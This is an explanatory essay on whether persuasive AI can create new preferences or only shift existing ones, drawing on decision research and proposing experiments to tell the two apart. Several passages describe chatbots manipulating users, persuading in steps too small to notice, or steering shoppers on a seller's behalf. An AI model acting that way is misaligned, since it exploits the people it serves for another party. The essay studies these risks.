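# Can persuasive AI create new preferences, or only shift existing ones?

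## What is a preference, and where do preferences come from?

Persuasive AI means AI systems whose output leads people to change what they believe, want or do. A familiar example is a chatbot that recommends a product or argues for a policy. How much such systems can influence people depends partly on whether people already have preferences when they face a choice or work out what they prefer at that point. Standard economic theory assumes that they already have them. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence against that assumption, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret it.

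### Preferences, beliefs, attitudes and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether the person states it or shows it by choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. A preference is an evaluation, so it differs from a belief, which concerns a matter of fact. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so it differs from the claim that one thing simply is better than another. It is also comparative, unlike "good" and "desired", which can describe one thing on its own.

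Preferences differ from beliefs, attitudes and values. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) uses the example of a man shopping for his first baby stroller. He reads that one model weighs seven kilograms and now holds a belief, which may be false. When he sees the stroller in the shop, he likes it immediately. This is an attitude, meaning a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. He wants his child to be safe at home, on the road and in the shop, so safety is one of his values. He would rather have this stroller than the bulkier one next to it, which is a preference. He could like both strollers and still prefer one. He could also learn that the seven kilograms was a misprint and care about safety just as much.

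Values are broader than attitudes. The psychologist Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate people across situations and give them standards to judge by, whereas an attitude usually concerns a specific object. Schwartz also calls values beliefs tied to feeling, so the distinctions between these terms are less sharp than the definitions suggest. Not every attitude comes from a value. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* gives the example of a person who likes skiing simply because it is fun. People also rank their values, and a person's value priorities are the relative importance they give to broad goals, such as achievement or care for others, at a given moment.

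### Attributes and weights

Decision researchers often describe a preference as the outcome of a sum. An attribute is a feature on which options differ and about which a person may or may not care, such as price or ease of folding. In the multi-attribute model, a person's overall judgement of an option *x* is

*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*s*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*x*)

Here *s*₁(*x*) is the score the person believes the option has on the first attribute, and *w*₁, the attribute weight, is how much that attribute counts. The person prefers the option with the higher total.

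Suppose the man with the strollers cares only about lightness and cheapness, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. He scores the first stroller 8 for lightness and 4 for cheapness, and the second 3 and 9. The totals are 6.4 and 5.4, so he prefers the first. Then a friend tells him the first stroller is heavier than he thought, and he lowers its lightness score to 5. Its total drops to 4.6, so he switches to the second. He would also have switched if the friend had instead convinced him to swap the two weights, because the totals would then have been 5.6 and 6.6. Someone who saw only the purchase could not tell whether his beliefs about the strollers or his weights had changed.

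The model takes the weight a person gives each attribute as given, but a newcomer may not have settled those weights. In Hoeffler and Ariely's example, a first-time buyer notices that some strollers are heavy and others light. He doesn't know whether to prefer a heavy one, which may be more stable, or a light one, which may be easier to steer, and he is unsure how much heaviness should matter. A parent who has already owned a heavy stroller is certain on both points.

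### Preference reversals

If attribute weights belong to a person the way height does, every method of measuring them should give the same result. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value, or average gain over many plays, is almost the same for both, at $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot.

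In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of a series of such pairs. About an hour later they imagined owning a ticket to each bet, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot, even though choosing and pricing should give the same ranking, since both express what a bet is worth to the person. On a four-point scale, students rated their preference for the safe bet just as strong when they later reversed it (3.10) as when they did not (3.06), so indifference does not explain the reversals.

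Those bets were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another experiment in which 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and several chances to reconsider. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted an interview with one student, who three times chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him trade it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The experimenter could then repeat the cycle, gaining 150 points each time without anyone playing a bet. Decision theorists call this a money pump. When the experimenters pressed the 11 students who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only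 after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people using different procedures for the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. Results from 49 further pairs fit this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but prize size did not affect which bet they chose. Differences in the possible loss strongly affected choices but did not affect prices. In terms of the multi-attribute model, the weight people gave each feature depended on whether they were asked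 to price the bets or choose between them.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes economists' efforts to eliminate the effect. He and Lichtenstein had repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 87% of the players who chose the safe bet in one pair priced the long shot higher. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed a study to address 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Later teams eliminated them, but only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

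The betting results matter for preferences in general because theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking will yield the same ranking. When they yield opposite rankings, we can't tell from the answers alone which is the real preference and which is the mistake. Slovic and others concluded that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar options work out their preferences when a question or choice arises, instead of retrieving them from memory, and that how the question is asked affects the result. Preferences formed this way are called constructed preferences.

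The betting experiments support this conclusion only in part, because everyone in them already liked winning money and disliked losing it. The reversals are evidence that the weight people give each attribute depends on the question they are asked, but that is far from evidence that a question can make people care about something they didn't care about before.

### Discovered, constructed or inherent?

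Plott drew a different lesson than Slovic did. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Robert Sugden sets out in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). According to this hypothesis, people have coherent preferences, but biases may keep their early decisions in an unfamiliar task from revealing them. With enough incentive and practice, people make considered choices that reflect those preferences. The hypothesis therefore attributes preference reversals to inexperience with the task.

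The evidence is mixed. Ferreira and Gravel report in *Revealing preference discovery* that, in several experiments, people's choices moved closer to standards of rationality as they gained experience. Sugden, who tested the hypothesis with colleagues around 2000, reports that violations of those standards often persisted even after repeated, paid practice. Both reports can be right if experience reduces violations without eliminating them. *Preference discovery* (2025) describes an online experiment in which researchers assigned each participant a set of tastes for fictitious goods, which the participant had to learn by trial. People learned most of their tastes but not all, since trying new things was costly, and they reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. The experiment helps explain how people discover tastes they already have, but it can't show that real shoppers have such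 tastes, because the researchers assigned the ones it studied.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's method. As Sugden recounts, Kahneman thought it was a mistake to treat rational choices as needing no explanation and use psychology to explain only the errors. He compared choice to eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog, and this illusion shows that they use blur to judge distance on clear days too. Likewise, the processes behind a reversal may also be at work in choices that look consistent.

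Hoeffler and Ariely take a middle position, arguing that people new to a category construct their preferences and that experience then stabilises them. They tested this with unpleasant noises, about which nobody was likely to have a settled preference. The noises varied in loudness, length and the points a listener earned for enduring them. Some of the 84 students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between pairs, either easy pairs in which one noise was plainly the better option or hard pairs that required a trade-off. Preferences stabilised fastest among students who faced the trade-offs.

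Plott's supporters could accept that result. The hard choices may have helped the students discover how much they had always minded loudness, or they may have settled something that had been undecided. In its discussion of incomplete preferences, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps with exactly one resolution, which reflection or experience can uncover, from gaps with several, where nothing determines in advance which one the person will reach. Either kind of gap could end in a stable preference. Better evidence for construction would be finding that similar people who had different experiences formed different preferences, each of them stable.

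The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson accepts that context shapes many choices but thinks researchers have generalised too freely from rather unusual tasks. He argues that people also have inherent preferences, which make them receptive to some features and combinations of features and unreceptive to others, even in products that nobody has made yet. A person who has never tasted cardamom may already be disposed to like it. These dispositions matter most when people experience the thing itself, and a persuader who drew attention to the right feature would be triggering a disposition that already existed. A reply to Simonson, *Preference construction and preference stability*, counters that constructed preferences can be stable too, that construction can affect how people experience a thing as well as what they expect of it, and that the notion of an "inherent" preference is unclear. The last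 objection has some merit, because if every new liking counts as proof of an earlier disposition, no observation could count against the theory. It becomes testable once someone predicts, before any persuasion starts, which unfamiliar features people will like and which they won't.

### What a chatbot adds

Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and generate language. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count a system's output as persuasive when it is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A chatbot can persuade through facts and sound reasons or through manipulation, even if no developer designed it to persuade. In their account, conversation matters because a system can adjust its approach to each reply,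 and because a long exchange leaves room for persuasion in steps too small for the user to notice.

Asking people what they want can also influence what they want. Suppose a shopping assistant asks the man with the strollers whether he often takes the bus. The assistant learns about his needs from the answer, but the question may also be what first makes him think about how light a stroller is. Lichtenstein and Slovic got different rankings of the same bets by asking in two different ways, and a chatbot also has to choose a way of asking, which may affect the answer.

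If the man's attribute weights are fixed, the assistant can change his choice only by changing his beliefs about the strollers. It can inform or mislead him, and checking its statements against the facts would catch most problems. If he has weights he hasn't discovered yet, the assistant can help or hinder him in discovering them. But if he forms his weights during the conversation, the assistant helps create his preference even if everything it says is true.

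Doctors faced this problem first. Slovic reports an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent, in which a physician supplies the information and the patient decides. This makes sense if patients already have preferences. But if they construct their preferences while the physician describes and frames the options, the physician inevitably helps construct them. MacLean thought physicians should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for doing so.

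## What is the difference between forming a preference and shifting one?

A chatbot can lead someone to buy different boots by correcting a mistaken belief about them, by making comfort matter more to the buyer, or by bringing up a feature the buyer hadn't considered, such as width. Making comfort matter more is a preference shift, a change in the strength or direction of a preference the person already had. Bringing up width might lead to preference formation, in which a person comes to care about an attribute, option or goal they had no preference about before, or it might only remind the buyer of something they already cared about.

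### Three routes to the same purchase

Suppose a hiker is choosing between two pairs of boots, A and B, and cares only about price and comfort. She gives A 8 for price and 5 for comfort, and B 5 for price and 7 for comfort, where a higher price score means cheaper boots. Her attribute weights are 0.6 for price and 0.4 for comfort. The multi-attribute sum is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 for A and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 for B, so she prefers A. Then she talks to a shopping chatbot and buys B.

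The chatbot may have changed a belief. If she learns that A's comfort score is really 2, A drops to 5.6 and B wins with 5.8. It may instead have shifted her weights to 0.3 for price and 0.7 for comfort, which gives A 5.9 and B 6.4. Or it may have led her to consider width. If A scores 2 on width and B scores 9, and she gives width a weight of 0.3 and scales the old weights by 0.7, to 0.42 for price and 0.28 for comfort, then A gets 5.36 and B 6.76.

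Every route ends in the same sale and reverses her ranking of A and B, so each one shifts her preference between these two pairs. If any new preference formed, it was about width.

Further choices can distinguish between the routes. Boots C and D are equally wide, but C is cheaper (7 on price against 5) and less comfortable (5 on comfort against 7). Boots E and F are equally comfortable, at 6, but F is wider (8 on width against 3) and slightly more expensive (5 on price against 6).

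| What changed | A or B? | C or D? | E or F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | A | C | E |
| Her belief about A's comfort | B | C | E |
| The weights on price and comfort | B | D | E |
| Width entered the judgement | B | C | F |

If she now picks D over C, comfort has come to matter more to her relative to price. If she still picks C but pays extra for the wider F, width has started to matter to her, while she still trades off price and comfort at 3 to 2. Showing this takes more than one purchase, but a few well-chosen ones are enough if her beliefs about the other boots haven't changed.

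### Preferences that depend on what comes to mind

The hiker could have known all along that boots differ in width. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a model of how an attribute like that can start to matter. They assume that people judge options only by certain properties, which they call motivationally salient. The set of salient properties, *M*, can change from one situation to the next. What stays the same is a ranking of combinations of properties, which they call the weighing relation and write as ≥. A person in state *M* finds option *x* at least as good as option *y* if and only if

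{properties in *M* that *x* has} ≥ {properties in *M* that *y* has}

Their example is a choice among four cakes that differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The person ranks sweet and healthy together highest, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When health becomes salient too, she prefers the healthy one. Her ranking of the combinations, which is her weighing relation, is the same in both situations, and she needn't have learned anything about cakes in between.

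An earlier paper comes closer to the boots calculation. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, treat options as points on several dimensions, so that a boot can be more or less wide. They prove that, under two conditions, a person's preferences follow a sum over the salient dimensions alone:

*u*ₛ(*x*) = Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), for every dimension *j* in the salient set *S*

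Here *v*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the value the person attaches to option *x*'s position on dimension *j*, which for the boots is weight times score. One condition is that a person is indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension. The other, in its simpler version, is that a newly salient dimension can change the preference between two options only if they differ on it. The hiker still chose C over D after width entered her judgement because the two don't differ on width. If talk of width had also flipped that choice, the chatbot would have done more than add an attribute.

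A person can start to care about a new dimension of a choice without changing any beliefs. Dietrich and List describe a wine drinker who knows something about a wine's acidity and oak but has never cared about either. People can also stop caring about a dimension. A poor person who grows rich may stop caring about what matters to the poor while still remembering what they knew about poverty.

Dietrich and List argue that one added assumption makes their model testable, though it may seem flexible enough to explain any choice after the event. If at most three properties can be salient at a time, for instance, a person can sort options into no more than eight ranks (2 × 2 × 2), and someone who reliably distinguished nine would refute the theory. It is harder to say which properties are salient. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Schwarz imagines a person who prefers coffee to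 peppermint tea for the taste, with the coffee in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We would predict the same choice if we took the colour of the cup to be the salient property. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by serving some of the coffee in blue cups. Likewise, a study of boots has to include wide ones that are uncomfortable and narrow ones that are comfortable.

### Is formation only a shift from zero?

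In the boots calculation, forming a preference about width is arithmetically a shift that starts at zero, since it raises width's weight from 0 to 0.3. But people can give width a weight of zero for different reasons, and the arithmetic doesn't distinguish between them.

Three hikers would all choose E over F at the start because it is cheaper, but they differ in their attitudes to width. The first has considered width and decided that it doesn't matter to her. In Dietrich and List's terms, her value for width is flat, meaning it is the same for every boot. They show that adding a flat dimension leaves preferences unchanged, so a chatbot's reminders about width won't affect what she buys. The second got blisters from narrow boots years ago and hasn't thought about width since, so her preference is dormant. A reminder will move her towards wide boots, and only in that direction. The third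 has never had a view on width, and no existing disposition settles which way she would go.

Only the third hiker can form a preference about width in the full sense, and Dietrich and List's model cannot represent her. In the model, everyone already has a value for each dimension, including those they aren't thinking about. Dietrich and List allow that people must acquire a weighing relation at some point but don't explain how. Their model is therefore close to Simonson's view that people have inherent preferences, which a persuader can only trigger.

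The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, criticise the model on related grounds. The model doesn't cover people who have no preference between two options and then acquire one. It also can't explain some changes that seem possible. They imagine a student, Paris, for whom lots of mathematics always makes a university course worse. Under the model, she will never prefer a mathematical physics course to a medical course with a great professor, whatever becomes salient to her. For Paris to become a keen mathematician, the weighing relation would have to change, and they see no principle of rationality or law of psychology that forbids such a change.

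Attribute priming, or bringing to mind an attribute the person wasn't considering, differs from preference formation. A chatbot that mentions width may activate a preference one customer already had and help create a new one in another. Researchers have to determine by experiment which of these happened.

### Do basic tastes ever change?

Some economists would deny that the third hiker forms a new taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people." On their theory, people combine market goods with time, skill and knowledge to produce what they actually want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A person who comes to love good music has the same tastes but has become better at getting enjoyment from an hour's listening.

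They applied this to advertising, opposing the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that advertising's function was "to bring into being wants that previously did not exist." In the simplest version of their model, a household that buys *x* units of a product believes it gets *g* × *x* units of the commodity, so the price of one unit of the commodity is the product's price divided by *g*. Suppose the hiker wants comfort and thinks a £120 pair of boots provides six units of it, or £20 a unit. A chatbot tells her that wide boots prevent blisters, and she now expects eight units. By her estimate, comfort now costs £15 a unit, and she buys the boots. Her taste for comfort hasn't changed, whether or not the chatbot was right about blisters.

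This undermines the last column of the table. If the hiker comes to believe that F's width raises its comfort from 6 to 8, F scores 6.2 and E scores 6.0 under her old weights, so she pays extra for the wider boots even though she gives width itself no weight.

Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis of fixed tastes can't be proved directly, and defended it as the most useful way to explain behaviour. But one can nearly always think of some older wish that a new liking might serve. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that the extra assumptions needed can end up more complicated than the change of taste they replace. To explain heroin addiction, for instance, Stigler and Becker needed a commodity called "euphoria" and an assumption about how demand for it responds to its price. Since heroin alters the brain, it would be surprising if it never altered what people want.

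Dietrich and List raise difficulties with treating every change of preference as a response to new information. On the standard theory of learning, people revise probabilities they already assign, so someone would need to have already assigned probabilities to outcomes she had never thought of. Information also accumulates, whereas preferences can go back and forth. A man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he knows he would want a drink once inside, even though going in would teach him nothing about wine.

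These replies make it plausible that tastes sometimes change, but they don't show that the hiker's did. To tell whether they did, we need to distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference derived if it rests on another preference together with a belief. Someone who wants the lottery ticket in a stranger's left hand because they have learned it is the winning one has a derived preference. A preference that rests on no other is fundamental. The content of a preference doesn't determine which kind it is. One believer may want to do good because God commands it, while another may want to obey God because God commands what is good. A person can also want something in both ways, like a citizen who values democracy in itself and also thinks it reduces corruption.

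We can test whether the hiker wants width only for comfort by having her walk in both pairs until she is satisfied that the narrow one is just as comfortable. If she no longer cares about width, she wanted it only for comfort, as Stigler and Becker would expect. If she will still pay for the wider pair, comfort can't be the whole explanation. Stigler and Becker could propose another wish she already had, such as looking like a serious hiker, but we can test that too.

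Even if she wanted width only for comfort, she had no preference between wide and narrow boots before, and now she does. Stigler and Becker don't deny that demand for particular products changes. It is therefore best to separate two claims. The weaker claim is that a chatbot gave someone a new preference about an attribute, perhaps as a means to an old end. The stronger claim is that it gave them a new end. Evidence for the weaker claim isn't necessarily evidence for the stronger one, which matters more when the subject is someone's politics or values.

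### An experiment that could decide

The experiment should begin by using each person's choices to measure how much they care about width. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data on 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of chatbot responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features raised their ratings. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as instructions they had written for an AI.

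Market researchers measure attribute weights with conjoint analysis. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes this method as assuming the same kind of sum as the multi-attribute model. A researcher varies price, comfort and width independently over many choices to work out how much each one counts. The researcher has to estimate the weights for each person, because an average weight of zero for width could mean either that nobody cares about it or that half the people want wide boots and half want narrow ones.

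Next, the researchers randomly assign people to one of four conversations. Here the chatbot promotes a particular wide boot to people who, like the hiker, care most about price.

| Group | What the chatbot does | What formation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Profile matching | Recommends the boot as good value | More people buy it, but the weight on width stays near zero |
| Attribute priming | Asks about the person's feet and discusses width | The weight on width rises |
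| Generic message | Praises the boot in general terms | Some more people may buy it, but the weight on width stays near zero |
| No persuasion | Talks about something unrelated | No change |

The generic message shows how much of any effect comes from simply urging someone to buy. The profile-matching group matters because matching may well sell more boots than priming. Selling more boots doesn't show that a new preference has formed, so the researchers need to compare weights as well as purchases.

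After talking with the chatbot, people choose among products it never mentioned, such as running shoes or ski boots. Someone who now cares about width has a reason to pay more for wide running shoes, but someone who has only learned to like one boot does not.

The choices should also require people to give something up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people supported a petition and whether they signed it. In one study, a chatbot instructed to give information about the issue had nearly three times the effect of other approaches on support (0.20 against 0.07), but a similar effect on signing. In another, the informational approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behaviour. Similarly, agreeing that width matters is easy and may not predict whether someone will spend £15 on it.

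The next step is to tell people what the chatbot was trying to do and let them choose again. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) let participants revise their choice between keeping a product and taking cash after they learned which products were sponsored. For the boots, debriefing should also correct anything false the chatbot said. If the preference then disappears, it depended on the false claim or on not knowing about the persuasion. A preference that survives is better evidence, but only if the researchers check that people have given up the false belief.

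The last measurement comes some weeks later. An attribute can be salient for only a few days, and a preference that fades with it is weak evidence that a new one formed. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested people again after 14 to 16 days, which is a reasonable minimum. The follow-up shouldn't single out width, since that would bring it to mind again, but it can include width as one attribute among several, in the same choices for every group.

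### Why the direction should be random

Suppose all of this succeeds, and people who discussed width with the chatbot still pay for wide boots weeks later. Most people may always have been disposed to like wide boots, and the chatbot may merely have reminded them. To rule this out, the researchers should randomly assign the chatbot to argue for wide boots or for narrow ones. A person can't have been disposed all along to prefer both, so if the same person would have ended up with whichever preference the chatbot argued for, it didn't uncover a latent one.

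Nobody can observe the same person forming a first preference twice, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. But each group may move in the direction the chatbot argued for only because the chatbot brought out dormant preferences. Suppose 60% of people have a dormant liking for wide boots and 40% for narrow ones. Praising wide boots to one group could bring out the first liking, and praising narrow boots to another could bring out the second, so the groups would look very different even if nobody had formed a new preference.

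If the two success rates add up to more than 100%, some people could have been persuaded either way. Suppose a chatbot argues for wide boots to one randomly assigned group and for narrow boots to another. Afterwards, 75% of the first group will pay extra for wide boots, and 65% of the second will pay extra for narrow ones. Because the assignment was random, both figures describe the same kind of people. If each person could be persuaded in only one direction, the two figures could total at most 100%. They total 140%, so at least 40% of people would have gone whichever way the chatbot pushed them.

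Existing persuasion studies often try to move each person's opinion in only one direction. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots argued only for immigration and only against the minimum wage. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people, the persuasive chatbot argued against whatever position each person already held on a universal basic income. Both designs suit the studies' aim of testing whether AI can change opinions, but they can't show whether the same people would have moved just as easily the other way.

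The study by Teng and colleagues looks closer to the ideal, because its 53 participants became both stricter and more lenient in judging moral wrongs. But the direction depended on each participant's first rating of an act on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. So it never pushed people toward the end of the scale they had started nearer to. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the second time anyway, which is called regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but we still don't know whether someone who began at 8 would have moved to 9 as readily as to 7.

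Randomizing the direction of persuasion can't alone show that someone has acquired a new end. A case for wide boots might appeal to comfort and a case for narrow ones to grip on steep rock, and a hiker may have cared about both for years. Her preference about width would then be new and would depend on which case she heard, but it would still serve an old end. To show that she had acquired a new end, the researchers would also have to remove the link between width and both comfort and grip, and find that she still cared about width.

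### Other explanations to rule out

New information is the most obvious alternative explanation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, the people who changed their minds mostly credited the facts, evidence and logic the AI had given them. People aren't always right about what persuaded them, but a shopping chatbot usually supplies facts too. The simplest precaution is to give all four groups the same fact sheet, including the width of every boot and what is known about width and comfort.

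Researchers should also ask people to score the boots before and after the conversation. They can then combine the new scores with the old weights to predict each person's choice. When the hiker learned that A's comfort was 2, her old weights already predicted that she would buy B, so there was no change of preference left to explain. If her scores stay the same and she buys B anyway, her weights have probably changed or a new attribute has come in. Facts can also cause changes that aren't derived. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all interest in company after a letter brings news of a death. The news changes what the person wants, even though they don't reason from it to a new view of parties.

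Participants may also pick wide boots to please the experimenter. Randomizing which way the chatbot pushes doesn't solve this, since someone eager to please will follow it either way. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) draws on the economist Daniel Zizzo to distinguish participants who take cues about the task's purpose from those who feel social pressure. Showing each person only one version of the experiment reduces the cues because they can't compare versions. The problem may be smaller than it sounds, since the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, according to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), found in tests with over 12,000 people that telling participants the hypothesis didn't alter treatment effects. Still, a chatbot that spends ten minutes praising wide boots gives a stronger hint than most surveys do. Researchers can reduce the problem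 by charging real money, which makes politeness expensive, and by presenting the follow-up as an unrelated study.

Finally, the first measurement may create the concern it is meant to detect. A hiker who has just made 20 choices between boots of different widths has been reminded of width 20 times. Researchers can address this by having a random half of each group skip that measurement. If people in the no-persuasion group later give width the same weight whether or not they took the first measurement, the questions probably had little effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with LLMs affect people's value priorities, reports a related check in which repeating the same sequence of measurements without an LLM produced no reliable shift from the baseline. That result is more reassuring for values than for boot width, because people have usually thought about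 their values before but may never have considered boot width until asked.

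## Could people be led to care about new attributes before there were chatbots?

Repeatedly asking a hiker about boot width may make width matter to her. Two decades ago, researchers found a similar effect with a simple program that recommended tents. Other experiments from that period used pictures, decoys and arbitrary numbers to change what people chose or how much they would pay. They give fairly good evidence that preferences shift, but cases in which someone came to care about something new are much harder to find.

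### A program that asked about two attributes

The marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray published the tent experiment in 2003 as *Preference Construction and Persistence in Digital Marketplaces*, and describe it again in a chapter of *Online Consumer Psychology* (2005), edited by Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch. All participants shopped for a backpacking tent in an online store with a recommendation agent, a program that asks shoppers what matters to them and lists the products in order of fit. It asked one group how important a tent's weight and warranty were, and the other group about durability and the fabric of the fly, the tent's outer sheet. The program then ranked the tents only on the two attributes it had asked about, although shoppers could still look at all of them.

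In a store where lighter tents were less durable, the vast majority of shoppers chose a tent that was better on the attributes the program had asked about. Real shopping programs also ask about only some attributes, since a product may have dozens and few buyers would answer questions about them all. Sellers can pick the questions that suit them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* takes its title from programs that help buyers choose while steering them on a seller's behalf.

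Häubl and Murray discuss three explanations. The questions may have primed the attributes, making them come to mind more easily. The ranked list may have made it easier to compare tents on the attributes that determined their order. Or shoppers may have assumed that a sensible designer would ask only about what matters, and so treated the questions as advice. Häubl and Murray favour the last explanation because the effect disappeared in another version of the store, where the more durable tents were also lighter. They think neither priming nor the list can explain why it disappeared.

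But the multi-attribute sum predicts the disappearance whatever the cause. Suppose one tent scores 8 for lightness and 4 for durability, and another scores 4 and 8. With weights of 0.6 on lightness and 0.4 on durability, the first tent wins by 6.4 to 5.6, and swapping the weights makes the second win. If the first tent instead scores 8 on both attributes and the second 4 on both, the first wins under any weights. When one tent is better on both attributes, a shopper's weights could change a great deal without changing what she buys.

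Better evidence for the advice explanation comes from what the experimenters told shoppers about the questions. Shoppers who read that other consumers considered the chosen attributes important searched for an average of 63 seconds. Those who read that consumers considered them unimportant searched for 84 seconds and looked at more tents. So people took the reason for the questions into account, at least in deciding how much to search. A shopper who concludes that experienced campers care about fly fabric has acquired a new belief, and her interest in fabric may come from an old wish for a good tent.

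After the shopping trip, participants chose between pairs of tents without the program. Those whose preferences it had affected showed a 48% greater preference for the attributes it had asked about than for the others. The effect therefore outlasted the program, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would have lasted until the next camping season. In *Designing Marketplaces of the Artificial*, Johnson, Lohse and Mandel (2004) also ask whether such effects last, or whether experience of a market would weaken them. If the "affected" shoppers were those who had bought what the program favoured, they would include people who had wanted a light tent all along, so the 48% may partly reflect existing preferences.

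Even if we accept the result, it is closer to a preference shift than to preference formation. Hardly anyone wants a heavier or flimsier tent, so shoppers already preferred light, durable ones. Because everyone used the program, we can't tell whether its questions made shoppers care more about some attributes or neglect the rest. Fly fabric is the most likely example of something people hadn't considered, but the program always asked about it together with durability.

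### Clouds and pennies

Mandel and Johnson (2002), in *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, changed only the background of a web page. In one experiment, people shopping for a sofa saw an introductory page with either clouds, meant to suggest comfort, or pennies, meant to suggest price, and then chose between a comfortable sofa and a cheaper one. According to figures published by the usability firm Human Factors International, 39.5% chose the cheaper sofa after seeing clouds and 49% after seeing pennies. Of the people who saw neither picture, 49% also chose the cheaper sofa, so the clouds seem to account for the whole difference.

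The backgrounds also affected what people looked up. Those who had seen clouds spent about 14 seconds on pages about comfort and 7 on pages about price. Novices made different choices because of these differences in searching. Experts' choices also changed, but not because they had searched differently.

A novice who reads more about comfort learns more about it, and that alone could change which sofa she buys. The experts are therefore better evidence that a picture can directly change how much weight people give an attribute. But they are also the people most likely to have had views about sofas already, which makes them weaker evidence that new preferences can be formed.

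Psychologists have since come to doubt many priming results. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 published experiments with more than 6,000 people. One of the original experiments had found that a faint picture of money behind the instructions made people more supportive of the prevailing social system, but the replication found no such effect. That experiment measured political attitudes, so it doesn't refute the sofa result, but its method was similar enough that the sofa result needs its own large replication before it can be relied on heavily.

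Even if the effect is real, a primed thought usually fades quickly. Häubl and Murray suggest one way it could still have a lasting influence. Someone who buys a cheap sofa after seeing pennies may reflect on the purchase, decide that price is the sensible way to compare sofas, and keep comparing them by price. Her own reasoning would then sustain the preference after the prime had faded.

### Valuations that start from an arbitrary number

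In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further than changing attribute weights. They asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. For each of six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, the students said whether they would buy it at that price and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to real purchases.

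Students with high numbers offered much more. The fifth with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the rare wine above the ordinary one. "Coherent arbitrariness" means this combination of an arbitrary overall level of valuations and a sensible ranking of the products.

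Another experiment used unpleasant noises, which have no familiar market price. Participants considered a hypothetical payment of either 10 or 50 cents, then named the payment they would need to listen again. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those who had considered 10. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, so someone who saw only one group's answers would have found orderly preferences and no sign that the first number had affected them.

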